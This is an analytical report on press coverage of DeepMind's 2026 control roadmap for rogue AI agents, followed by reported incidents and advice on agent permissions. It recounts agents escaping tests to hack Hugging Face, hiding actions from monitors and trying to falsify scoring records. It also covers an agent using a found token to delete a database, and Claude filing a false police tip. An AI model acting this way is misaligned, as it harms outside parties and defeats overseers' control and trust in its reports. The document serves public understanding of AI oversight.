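On the day Rowe called the roadmap mundane, Michał Duszczyk of the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita took it as a sign that the people who build AI have started to fear it. His headline translates as "Silicon Valley changes front. AI's creators are beginning to fear their own models". The newspaper supplied the headline about bot sabotage and rebellious AI for sharing on social networks. In his introduction, Duszczyk writes that DeepMind's engineers see AI as "rebels and sophisticated deceivers", and concludes that algorithms could turn against their creators "at any moment".

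Kahn's article in Fortune described a company preparing for a danger. Duszczyk goes further and describes one that no longer trusts its own product. Two days later, Roger Montti used "admits" in a headline for Search Engine Journal, a site for search marketers.

### Two DeepMind reports in one article

Much of the alarm in Duszczyk's article comes from a different document, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which is about how AI might develop after it reaches human level, not about guarding Google's agents. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as a median person at most mental tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. It considers four routes from AGI to ASI (larger versions of AGI, new kinds of AI, AI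 that improves AI, and large collectives of agents) and what might slow progress along each.

Duszczyk links the two documents causally. After describing the advantages that machines have over people, he writes that this asymmetry forced DeepMind's engineers into a radical change of paradigm, and he introduces the roadmap as the resulting doctrine. Shah and Flynn gave a plainer reason, that alignment may fail. The approach also goes back to Redwood Research's 2023 work on AI control, so it didn't take a report on superintelligence to prompt it.

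Combining the documents also obscures their different time scales. The roadmap covers agents inside Google, some of which already write code there, while Genewein and colleagues write about systems that nobody has built. A reader who doesn't notice the switch from one document to the other could think that Google's new safeguards are meant to contain a superintelligence.

| Claim in Rzeczpospolita | DeepMind document | How close it is to the source |
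|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence will arrive in a series of waves | "From AGI to ASI" | A possibility, turned into a forecast |
| Effective computing power grows about tenfold a year | "From AGI to ASI" | Correct, though the estimate is Epoch AI's |
| Humanity faces a single collective mind | "From AGI to ASI" | One of several possible forms |
| Google's agents are potential insider threats | Roadmap | Correct |
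| The defences have 15 layers | Roadmap | About 15 measures, by Kahn's count |
| A prototype already scans agents' internal activity | Roadmap | Wrong system |
| The catalogue of threats adapts military standards | Roadmap | eWeek correctly calls the model for it a cybersecurity framework |
| Engineers see "rebels and sophisticated deceivers" | None named | No known source |

Duszczyk sensibly begins by dismissing the Hollywood idea of a "Day Zero" on which a machine wakes up and seizes control. But he then writes that DeepMind's researchers say outright that the change will come as a series of overlapping waves, when they are much more cautious. They write that progress "might" continue to accelerate, that this "could" make the picture of a single great step inaccurate, and that a series of changes "might" be a better description. They also leave room for explosive change within months,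 slow change over decades, and AGI turning out no more disruptive than the internet.

### From 11.25 to "ten times more powerful"

According to the article, the effective computing power of AI models grows about tenfold a year. This measure counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. If a new algorithm needs only a third as much computing to reach the same result, a company's existing chips can do the work of three times as many. Duszczyk gives the yearly factors behind this growth as 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms.

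The factors multiply. Each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing as it did a year earlier, and companies spend 2.5 times as many dollars, which gives 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 times as much computing. Algorithms that are three times as efficient bring the total to 3.75 × 3 = 11.25. The newspaper's tenfold figure reflects DeepMind's rounding. Genewein and colleagues explain in a footnote that they round 11.25 down to 10 as a conservative estimate. They credit the tenfold figure to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

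Over four years, growth of 10 times a year multiplies effective compute by 10,000, and growth of 11.25 times a year multiplies it by about 16,000. The uncertainty in the factors matters even more than that gap. Genewein and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithms contribute a gain of about 6 times a year, and using 6 instead of 3 would double yearly growth to 22.5 times. They warn that the true rate could be significantly larger or smaller than their figure.

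Duszczyk then misinterprets the number, writing that every year of delay in developing good oversight leaves people facing a system ten times more powerful, more capable and harder to tame. Ten times the effective compute doesn't make a system ten times as capable, and Genewein and colleagues call the relationship "unclear". New capabilities might grow in proportion to effective compute, or returns might diminish so sharply that tenfold growth every year produces only linear progress. Neither possibility shows how hard the system would be to control.

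In one of their examples, a company can afford to run 1,000 copies of a human-level AI, and the underlying model never improves. With ten times the effective compute each year, it could run 10,000 copies after one year and 100 million after five. People could hardly supervise 100 million workers by reading their output, so Duszczyk is right to worry that oversight may fall behind. But the difficulty in this case would be the number of agents, since none would be smarter than the first thousand.

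Duszczyk is even less careful about what such a population would be like. He writes that DeepMind is warning of a "homogeneous, instantly synchronising collective mind" whose culture will evolve millions of times faster than ours. The newspaper repeats the claim as a picture caption. Genewein and colleagues call it only "plausible" that cultural evolution among superintelligent machines would eventually be much faster than among people. They give no figure there for how much faster, and they write that nobody yet knows what societies of such machines would look like.

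They then describe several possibilities. Huge numbers of similar agents might share knowledge continuously, somewhat like the Borg, the hive-minded species in *Star Trek*. Very diverse agents might instead organise themselves through something like a market, or machines might inhabit a virtual world of their own. Of these possibilities, Duszczyk reported only the Borg.

### Rebels, layers and a thought scanner

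The best evidence for an admission in Duszczyk's article is the claim that DeepMind's engineers called their own models rebels, but Duszczyk doesn't attribute the phrase to any particular document or person. The closest wording in Shah and Flynn's post is "a potential rogue employee". Neither "rebels" nor "deceivers" appears in the opening sections of Genewein and colleagues' *From AGI to ASI*, which define superintelligence and compare machines with people.

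Duszczyk most likely coined the words himself. He often puts quotation marks round figurative language, as with AI's "thoughts" and "brain". He also contrasts the rebels with "meek assistants", another quoted phrase that sounds more like a journalist's than an engineer's. Readers had no good way to tell whose words these were, because he introduces both phrases as what DeepMind's documents show.

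Duszczyk does something similar in a passage about "From AGI to ASI", where he puts in quotation marks a sentence that describes people as prisoners of their very low bandwidth, meaning that they take in and pass on information slowly. The idea is in the report, but Genewein and colleagues don't use that sentence where they compare digital and biological intelligence. They also include a counterargument, which Duszczyk leaves out, that slow communication could partly be an advantage because it may force people to form deep, general models of the world.

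The "15 layers" probably come from Kahn's article in Fortune, which described "some 15 different ways" to reduce the risk. The change in wording matters because an agent would have to get past every layer. If 15 independent layers each missed one harmful action in ten, only one such action in a quadrillion would get through. But only a few of Kahn's measures might apply to a given action, and some, such as activity logs, don't block anything. The mistake makes Google look far better protected than it is, even though the article is meant to alarm readers.

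Duszczyk's worst factual error about the roadmap is confusing DeepMind's prototype with a separate proposal. After describing the proposal to look for warning signs in a model's internal activity, including the comparison with a brain scan, he writes that the company has already deployed an internal prototype "of this system" to guard its coding agents. But the prototype that reviewed a million coding tasks is a different system, and in Kahn's account inspecting a model's inner workings was still only a proposal. "This system" could mean the defences as a whole, but few people would read it that way straight after a sentence about the brain scanner, so Polish readers were likely to conclude that Google already inspects its models' internal activity.

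Duszczyk does report DeepMind's reassurance that truly dangerous, fully autonomous systems don't exist yet, but only in a subordinate clause more than halfway through the available part of his argument about machines outrunning people. The reassurance contradicts his introduction, because if such systems don't exist, today's algorithms can't turn on their creators "at any moment", at least not in the way he suggests.

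The word "beginning" in the headline is also doubtful, since a Fortune headline in April 2025 reported DeepMind's warning about threats that could "permanently destroy humanity". "Fear" is doubtful too, at least for Shah, the scientist who spoke most about the roadmap. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him in December 2025, Shah finds catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely, and takes it seriously enough to have built a career on it. He had worked on the risk for years, so publishing a plan for it doesn't show that he changed his position. Duszczyk's claim about Silicon Valley is based on documents from one company, which has its head office in London.

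### What Search Engine Journal called an admission

Montti's headline of 24 June, "Google DeepMind Admits Large-Scale AI Agent Deployment Is Unsafe Today", was the bluntest of the week. The accompanying description attributes a broader view to an unnamed senior staff research scientist at DeepMind, who was speaking about agents on the web: "any system at scale will naturally fail". In the slightly different summary in the site's news feed, the scientist warns that scale "makes failure inevitable". Both are paraphrases, apparently of an interview, so the scientist's own words may have been more careful or more alarming. Neither mentions the roadmap or DeepMind's other publications of 18 June.

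The view in the description doesn't justify the headline. The headline presents one scientist's remark about any large system as an admission by Google DeepMind about AI agents, and "admits" suggests that the company had previously denied or hidden something. "Will naturally fail" is also a weaker claim than "unsafe today", because large systems often fail without hurting anyone.

If an agent makes a harmful mistake once in every million tasks, and people give it a billion tasks a day, it will make about 1,000 harmful mistakes a day. Failure at that scale is practically certain, as it is with bank payments and parcel deliveries. Whether the service is safe depends on how much harm each mistake does and whether anyone can catch and reverse it. The scientist may have said something stronger about agents elsewhere in the interview, but the claim in the description also applies to email.

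### Millions of agents with different owners

Agents on the web do raise a problem that the roadmap was not designed to solve, because they interact with other people's agents. DeepMind had announced a research programme on this problem a week before it published the roadmap. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), dated 11 June, it offered researchers worldwide up to $10 million. The programme's partners are Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic foundation; the Cooperative AI Foundation; and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, supports the programme.

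Will Douglas Heaven reported the announcement in MIT Technology Review the same day. According to Heaven, Shah argues that a new class of risk appears once ordinary people have agents that work without human oversight and take instructions from other agents. TIC's en la Web's *Google DeepMind tiene miedo de sus propios agentes* (2026), a Spanish blog post about Heaven's article, lists fraud, cyberattacks and prompt injection among the dangers. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message to make an agent act on the attacker's behalf. An agent that passes on what it has read could also pass on the hidden instructions.

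Most groups of agents today work for a single person or company, according to *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, in which the Cooperative AI Foundation sets out the reasons for the programme. The foundation expects agents with different owners to share digital infrastructure more often, and it argues that making each model safe will then not be enough. For example, a shop's agent might state a wrong price, a comparison agent might repeat it, and a customer's agent might buy because of it. TIC's en la Web uses a similar chain to ask who would be responsible. The customer could lose money even if no agent had a bad goal and the customer checked that their own agent did exactly as they asked.

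Google can't solve this by treating agents as insiders, because it can't read the reasoning of other people's agents or stop their work. DeepMind's policy paper deals separately with systems of many agents.

In September, Constantin (2026) reported a small example in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*. DeepMind had given 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. One of them found a way to exploit the grading system, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. About 14% of the agents cheated despite instructions not to, while a quarter reported the cheating. A test of one agent might have found the original trick, but it couldn't have shown how quickly others would copy it or how many would report it. The agents also acted less uniformly than Duszczyk's collective mind would lead one to expect.

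### How much did Google admit?

There is a good case for calling the plan an admission of danger, because people tend to believe a statement more readily when it is awkward for the speaker. Google sells agents and made them a centrepiece of Google I/O, its developers' conference, in May. It also knows far more about their faults than any journalist does. If even Google says publicly that powerful agents need guarding, its customers have reason to wonder who is guarding theirs. Google has also backed its statements with engineering work, which is harder to dismiss as publicity.

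The blog TIC's en la Web made the argument more sharply a week before the roadmap appeared. Google had presented a future full of agents that book tables and negotiate with one another, and only afterwards asked for research into what might go wrong when they meet. The blog compares this to selling self-driving cars and then announcing a competition to study the accidents. Its author accepts that such a competition could save lives and that independent research would be slower without Google's money, but objects that the cars are already on the road and that their maker is paying for the study.

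Two days after his article on unsafe deployment, Montti (2026) covered a new Google feature in *Google Gemini Can Now Control Your Computer* and warned in the same headline that hackers were "already targeting AI agents". DeepMind's leaders were still giving warnings in October, when its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that agents could cause serious incidents within one or two years without better security, according to Correo's *Google DeepMind advierte que agentes de IA podrían causar incidentes graves* (2026).

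Although partly awkward for Google, the roadmap could also help it sell agents, because companies are more likely to buy from a supplier that seems to have thought about the risks. Shah and Flynn opened their post with the trillions of dollars that agents might be worth. A safety plan that helps sales can still be sincere, but it is weaker evidence of danger than a confession that only harmed Google.

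Planning for a failure also doesn't show that it has happened, and the roadmap guards against a hypothetical agent. Google has conceded that alignment might fail and that the harm could be serious enough to justify extra safeguards. Duszczyk's introduction wrongly implies that Google has also conceded that its agents are rebelling.

This reply is more convincing for the roadmap than for agents on the web. Google is building internal defences against a kind of agent that, as far as it has said, doesn't exist yet. But web agents were already on sale when DeepMind and its partners asked how to keep people safe among millions of them. Researchers had until 8 August to apply for the money, according to *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), a notice from Technion, the Israeli university, so any findings would come well after the products. The people funding the research evidently didn't think anyone had shown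 large-scale deployment to be safe, though this doesn't prove it was unsafe in June. Montti could have put the funders' view in a headline without using the word "admits".

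## How real the threat was: DeepMind's data and the incidents that followed

In June 2026 DeepMind gave no public example of an agent that had deliberately worked against Google. Its main evidence came from the prototype that had reviewed a million coding tasks. Shah and Flynn wrote that most of the flagged events "do not stem from adversarial intent". The agents had often misread an instruction or been too eager to do what a user wanted. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems.

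### What a million coding tasks can show

The prototype passes suspicious cases to people, and DeepMind matches each flagged event to its catalogue of rogue behaviour. The catalogue covers what an agent might do but not why, so somebody has to judge the intent separately. An agent that deletes a folder by mistake could end up under the same entry as one that deletes it on purpose.

Accidental data deletion is the only mishap that Shah and Flynn name. An agent asked to free up storage might delete files its user still needed. The user loses those files whatever the agent intended, so a finding about intent is a poor way to judge damage.

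Shah and Flynn don't say how many events were flagged, what share were not innocent or how serious the worst one was. "Majority" could mean 51% or 99.9%. They also don't say that the remaining events were hostile. Some may have been false alarms or cases that reviewers couldn't classify, and none may have been deliberate.

A company could truthfully write that most flagged events were innocent whether it had found two hostile ones or thousands. For example, two hypothetical companies each review a million tasks. The first flags 200 events and finds that 99% are innocent, which leaves 2 hostile ones. The second flags 20,000 and finds that 60% are innocent, which leaves 8,000. If the second company's monitors catch only half of all hostile actions, they missed another 8,000.

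DeepMind's post has no figure for missed actions either. This is the most serious gap because hostile agents are harder to catch than clumsy ones, so a set of flagged events will probably underrepresent deliberate acts relative to blunders.

Even if monitors that catch every hostile action found none in a million tasks, the true rate could still be about three in a million. At that rate, a million tasks would pass without a hostile action by chance about one time in twenty. If the monitors catch only half of hostile actions, the true rate could be about six in a million. Applying these figures to future agents also assumes that they will behave like past ones, which is doubtful when new models arrive every few months.

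The finding still plausibly describes Google's everyday problems in June. It fits the test eWeek cited, which found no unprompted scheming by Gemini. But the finding can't rule out a rare hostile agent, especially one that is good at hiding.

### Where readers found this evidence

Shah and Flynn introduced the finding with "It is important to note" but put it near the end of their post. Axios also put it near the end, and Kahn put it low in his Fortune article. None of the headlines in Fortune, Axios, The Decoder, eWeek or Tech.co mentioned it, so people who read only the headlines learned about rogue agents and insider threats but not about overeager agents.

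Axios also made the finding slightly stronger. Shah and Flynn wrote that flagged events "often" result from misinterpretation or overeagerness, but Axios attributed "most" of them to those causes. It called the flagged events "incidents", although monitoring can flag harmless actions.

In its next line, Axios paraphrased DeepMind as saying that "truly dangerous autonomous agents aren't here yet". Duszczyk reported a similar reassurance in Rzeczpospolita. The claim is hard to test because Axios didn't explain what would count as "truly dangerous". Nothing that followed in 2026 refuted it if it meant agents that can cause a catastrophe, but it was probably already out of date if it meant agents that attack real organisations without being told to.

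The evidence for that came three months later, when Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) published *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*. They found signs that AI agents had been getting round restrictions on their internet access since at least 6 March. The agents also tried three times to hack public data providers, twice in May and once on 20–21 June, two days after DeepMind published its plan. Cable and colleagues link at least some of this activity to groups of agents that others had already traced to OpenAI. DeepMind may not have known about any of this activity in June.

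### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal test of hacking skill had left their test environment and broken into some of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. The agents reached a limited amount of non-public data, according to *谷歌首席科学家警告：AI智能体攻击事件是“早期预警信号”*, an article by 刘 (2026) for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

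OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to test the limits of what the model could do. Rzeczpospolita's *Geoffrey Hinton ostrzega przed AI. Coraz trudniej będzie ją kontrolować* (2026) pointed this out in August and added that the summer's test incidents didn't mean AI had "rebelled" against people. The newspaper's tone was calmer after a real attack than it had been in June, when the threat was hypothetical and it used the words "rebellious AI" to promote its article on DeepMind's plan.

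The best evidence about the agents' motives is in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff worked at OpenAI for six days with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had set up a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

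There is a good case that these agents were simply trying too hard to get a high score on a test OpenAI had given them. Axios' *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark* (2026) took this view in July, saying the incident showed how aggressively agents may pursue the objectives they are given. Early accounts assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers.

METR's findings make that explanation less reassuring. The agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and they also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers. She compared them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage of the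 theft to swap it.

OpenAI ran the test to find out what its agents could do. The agents worked against that purpose by pursuing the score OpenAI had set as their target in ways that could have produced a false result. This is close to the work sabotage that Shah described to Fortune in June, though the agents showed no sign of a grudge against OpenAI.

Overeager and adversarial behaviour can therefore overlap. A bank trader who hides losses to earn a bonus doesn't want to ruin the bank, but the bank's controls still have to catch the trader. Insider threat programmes routinely deal with such people, so the comparison with an insider is a good one. DeepMind's reassurance is less convincing, because Shah and Flynn's phrase "overeagerness to achieve a user's goal" could also describe much of what happened at OpenAI. If DeepMind's reviewers used the category that broadly, some of the events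 they counted as innocent may have involved deception.

Some people rejected any talk of motive. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Bluesky user who argued that the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action. The columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that laboratories can be responsible for what their models do without fully controlling them. When another user objected that the models aren't sentient, he wrote that a company under attack probably won't care. The company may not care much about motive either, but the agent's owner should. Clearer instructions may fix a misunderstanding, but they won't do much about an agent that conceals what it is doing.

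The investigators had to rely on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the hack, to read the material. Cotra told Axios that the investigators don't believe that agent deceived them but can't confirm this. Dawn Song's worry about AI systems protecting one another therefore applies to investigations as well as to daily monitoring.

### Closer to a real insider

The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, whereas the roadmap is about agents at work inside a company. Other reports about OpenAI are closer to that situation, but the evidence for them is weaker. Platformer quotes a Reuters report, based on three unnamed people, that an agent had left notes in OpenAI's infrastructure on how to escape the company's internal constraints, apparently for future versions of itself. Reuters couldn't establish whether the notes were connected to the Hugging Face attack.

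According to the newsletter attacksurfaceai, OpenAI also said it had paused access to a model its staff were using. The model had got round internal controls and, in a separate case, deliberately disguised its actions from a monitor. METR mentions that agents compromised some of OpenAI's infrastructure after the Hugging Face attack, but it didn't investigate this.

If these accounts are accurate, they match DeepMind's threat model better than the Hugging Face attack does, because a model with legitimate access worked around its deployer's controls and hid what it was doing. But they don't show that the model was trying to harm OpenAI. An agent might hide its actions only because a monitor would keep it from finishing its task.

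### When most test runs go well

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. Wright (2026) suggests in *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* that this might have gone unnoticed if OpenAI hadn't made its own announcement less than two weeks earlier.

Google's models had done something similar. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all breached systems during tests by one outside company, Irregular. Irregular told all four developers in late July, and Google was the last to tell the public, even though it had published its roadmap for rogue agents in June. The roadmap probably didn't cover these tests.

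Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers invented a company for models to attack in a test, but the company's name matched a real internet domain. In the "vast majority" of runs the models stayed inside the simulation. In a handful they tried to get into the real domain, although nobody had told them to. This looks more like mistaken identity than disobedience, since the models had orders to attack a company of that name, but even a few attempts could have harmed the domain's owner.

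Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience. Rzeczpospolita reports that the institute ran a test 122 times with seven models, and that agents took unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of those runs, or about 8%. In one of the 10, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model invented people to pressure the programmers who maintain a software project, and after one programmer rejected its changes, it tried to hide what it had done. AISI urges caution because the test's design contributed to the result and there is no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests. The 8% rate therefore can't be applied to ordinary office work.

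### Claude on real websites

On 9 October Anthropic published "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use", which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In the best-known case, Claude used a Philadelphia police website to submit a false tip saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder. A spam filter stopped the message. According to 刘, the test asked Claude to carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and the instructions restricted some actions but didn't explicitly forbid submitting forms.

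Claude gained nothing by inventing the evidence, and the only harm to Anthropic was embarrassment. Any sensible employee would know not to invent evidence about a murder, even if no rule mentioned it. The agent lacked that judgment, so the incident is close to the misinterpretation that Shah and Flynn describe. It fits poorly with the image of a rogue employee, who understands the rules and breaks them.

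Other cases in Anthropic's report are harder to excuse because, in most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This goes beyond filling a gap in its instructions, even if the agent is only trying to finish the job. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported in October that the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". The case shows why response time, which DeepMind also measures, matters even when the agent means no harm.

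### Gemini agents told never to give up

Incidents reported in November involved agents apparently based on Google's own model. The original account, Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, describes three events in October during tests by another company, Trajectory Labs. Agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, but didn't reach any private data.

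The Polish technology site GeekWeek gave more detail in *Gemini wymknął się spod kontroli. Badacze musieli zatrzymać testy* ("Gemini got out of control. Researchers had to stop the tests"). According to GeekWeek, the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon with its built-in safeguards switched on, although Epoch AI hadn't independently verified which model was involved. The testers asked the agents for the official answers to mathematical problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up or stop. The agents got round several network restrictions and set up a shared notice board to exchange methods, much as OpenAI's agents had. Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November.

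GeekWeek's headline leaves out the instruction, which matters most for judging intent. These agents had an impossible goal and orders to persist, and DeepMind's March research had already linked scheming to such prompts, so their behaviour is weak evidence of disloyalty. It is much better evidence that a careless instruction can make an agent act like an intruder. Customers write careless instructions too, and the model's safeguards apparently didn't prevent the attempts.

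The case also shows how quickly the million-task review could become dated. Its findings can't show how Gemini 4 Argon behaves, because Google released that model on 13 October, according to GeekWeek, nearly four months after Shah and Flynn described the findings.

In most of these incidents, the agent did the most harm to someone other than its owner, such as Hugging Face, the Philadelphia police or Epoch AI. The insider comparison directs attention to what a company could lose, such as its research or its models' weights. That is a real concern, but an employer may also have to answer for harm its employees do to others. DeepMind's list of direct harms, as Kahn reported it in June, concentrated on Google's own assets, so it gave readers little idea that outsiders might be harmed first.

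### Hassabis's "warning shots"

On 14 October Demis Hassabis told a summit in Dublin that the year's hacking incidents were "early warning shots". The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reports that he thinks current systems aren't yet powerful enough to cause major damage, but that bigger incidents could come within a year or two if security doesn't improve. DeepMind had told Axios much the same in June, without the rough date. His view also implies that the damage had stayed small partly because the agents were weak, so better models would be more dangerous even if their intentions stayed the same.

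Hassabis was no longer DeepMind's chief executive when he said this, having stepped down in August, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took charge of the laboratory, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) correctly called Hassabis co-founder and chair on the day of the speech. InternetUA's *Глава Google DeepMind попередив про загрозу масштабних кібератак за допомогою ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, still described him as DeepMind's head.

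The phrase "warning shots" wasn't new either. Hassabis had used it on 14 July, while still chief executive, in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He was talking about cyber risks from AI in general, and OpenAI had not yet disclosed the Hugging Face attack. By October he could apply the phrase to agents that had broken into real systems without being told to.

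Much of the later coverage did not mention the June plan. Axios left it out of both its September article on containment and *AI's manifesto war*, although it had interviewed Shah about the plan. The second article cites Hassabis's July proposal for a standards body instead. Platformer's column, The News International and 刘 don't mention the June plan either. The reports on Hassabis's speech therefore missed the obvious question of how much of DeepMind's own plan Google had put into practice since June.

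Cotra's comments to Axios would have been a good starting point for that discussion. She called it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. She wants developers to produce models that aren't motivated to cheat. The OpenAI agents kept looking for ways round the controls because they were still trying to win. Her argument is a reason not to take Kahn's "pivot away" from alignment literally.

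## What readers and companies using agents took from the plan

Very few readers said publicly what they thought of the plan. Journalists, newsletter writers and companies selling security products published much more, telling readers how to view it. In his interview with Fortune, Flynn gave companies the most practical advice, which was about permissions.

### A handful of comments

On 18 June a user called falcor84 submitted Shah and Flynn's post to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. When a mirror site copied the page, the submission had no comments and one point, the number every submission starts with. Another user submitted the post on 22 June, and that submission had three points and no comments when the mirror copied it. People may have commented later.

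People interested in AI safety were warmer. On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, one commenter on the post *GDM AI Control Roadmap* called the plan "very promising" and added, "I will be impressed if GDM actually does all of these things". The commenter admitted to only "a very brief skim". On GreaterWrong, which carries the same post, another reader wrote "Yayyy!" after reading the summary but not the paper. The first comment is more useful because its praise depends on whether Google carries out the plan.

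One news aggregator reported entirely positive sentiment based on three comments. Even if half of all readers disliked the plan, three chosen at random would all like it one time in eight. The commenters were also self-selected, and people who visit an AI safety forum probably want AI companies to publish plans like this one.

Dawn Song was the only sceptic in the coverage among security and AI specialists outside DeepMind. Axios, Security Boulevard and the Miami Herald all quote her warning about AI systems that protect one another. No published survey appears to have measured the plan's effect on public opinion or companies' behaviour.

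Newsletters mostly tell readers how to react, rather than recording readers' own reactions. *Google Is Prepping For Rogue AI*, a Substack newsletter, concludes that the plan should make people "both more confident and more uneasy". It sensibly explains that a rogue agent need not be evil and may just pursue a task too aggressively. It also repeats Fortune's claim that DeepMind "pivots away" from alignment and calls this "a major admission", so at least part of its reaction is to Fortune's wording rather than to the plan.

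*From I Ask You Answer to I Say You Do*, a commentary for people who build software with agents, is more detailed but less reliable. It says DeepMind's review of a million coding tasks cut jailbreaks, which are attempts to persuade a model to break its rules, by 94%. Shah and Flynn's post contains no such figure. The commentary also says a second model checks each action before the agent takes it, but DeepMind's prototype reviewed the tasks afterwards.

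### Why an agent shouldn't borrow its user's permissions

Giving an agent the same access as the employee it works for is convenient, because the company has already decided what that employee may see. Flynn gave Kahn three reasons why the arrangement can break down:

- **It may be unclear whom the agent works for.** If a timetable starts an agent every night and four departments use the results, there is no obvious employee whose permissions it should copy.
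- **One agent may do the work of several roles.** Any one employee's permissions would then be too narrow for some of its tasks, while everyone's permissions combined would be far too broad for most of them.
- **A more capable agent may move between many processes.** Even permissions tied to a process, instead of a person, may not suit an agent that keeps changing from one process to another.

Suppose a company with 2,000 employees uses one agent for its finance and personnel work. The payroll manager asks the agent to check last month's overtime payments. The agent needs the hours and pay of the 60 people who worked overtime, so the system lets it read the payroll database. When the agent finishes six minutes later, its access ends.

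At 10:10 the same manager asks for a notice welcoming new staff. The agent requests access to the payroll database again, perhaps because it has just found names and start dates there. This time the system refuses, because the notice doesn't require salaries and the staff directory has the names. If the agent had the manager's own permissions, it could have opened the database both times, and a careless draft might have revealed the new employees' salaries to the whole company.

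Flynn also wants monitoring that compares an agent's behavior with what it normally does in each task. Reading 60 payroll records is normal for the overtime check. If the agent began reading all 2,000, the system could cut off its access even though the task allowed it to use the database.

Granting access by task means somebody has to decide what every task requires. A company with 40 databases has 1,200 combinations to settle if it grants access by role and has 30 roles, but 20,000 if it grants access by task and has 500 kinds of task. Managers will be tempted to save time by approving broad access, which would again give agents more access than their tasks require. Flynn described what companies need, but Kahn doesn't explain in the article how Google would keep such a system manageable.

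In August, Paweł Kulpa, a security expert at the firm Safesqr, gave simpler advice in Rzeczpospolita's *Agent AI dostaje klucze do firmy. I może wymknąć się spod kontroli* ("An AI agent gets the keys to the company. And it may slip out of control") (2026). He says an agent should have its own account with access only to what a particular task requires, preferably expiring when the task ends. A company could do this without first working out what normal behaviour looks like.

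Kulpa adds a reason that Flynn didn't give Kahn. If an agent uses the payroll manager's account, the logs may show that the manager opened the salary records, and an investigator may not be able to tell whether it was the manager or the agent. Michał Duszczyk, who wrote the article, had written about "rebels and sophisticated deceivers" for the same newspaper in June. In August he explained that an agent can cause an incident without bad intentions.

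Limiting an agent's own account may not be enough if the company leaves other credentials where the agent can find them. *From I Ask You Answer to I Say You Do* describes an April incident at the software company PocketOS, where a coding agent ran into a login problem during a test. The agent found an unrelated access token among the company's files, which gave it somebody else's access. It used the token to delete the live database and its backups in nine seconds, although its instructions forbade destructive operations.

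### How many companies do what Flynn warned against

The closest evidence is a survey of 228 IT and security professionals that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, ran in January, before the plan came out. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports that 31% said their organisations let agents operate under human identities and 43% said theirs used shared service accounts. Nearly three-quarters said agents often received more access than they needed, and 68% couldn't clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's, which is the logging problem Kulpa described.

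Only 33% reported changing or removing access policies in real time, as Flynn's proposal would require. More respondents, 49%, reported disabling an agent's identity or cancelling its credentials. That stops the agent altogether, so in the payroll example it would also lose access to the staff directory it needed for the notice.

Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. If the 228 respondents had been chosen at random, the 31% figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because people who answer an online survey about agents are not a random sample. In this survey, 85% of organisations already used agents in live operations, while the August article in Rzeczpospolita cites research finding that only 17% of businesses had deployed them. The two surveys may define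 an agent differently, but the Alliance's respondents probably worked for unusually early adopters.

Coverage also overstated the results. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* covered the same survey under a headline that continues "At most companies, nobody knows". Yet 28% of respondents named the security team as the main owner, 21% named development or engineering, 19% named IT and 9% named the identity and access team. Responsibility varied a good deal from company to company, but 77% of respondents named one of these teams.

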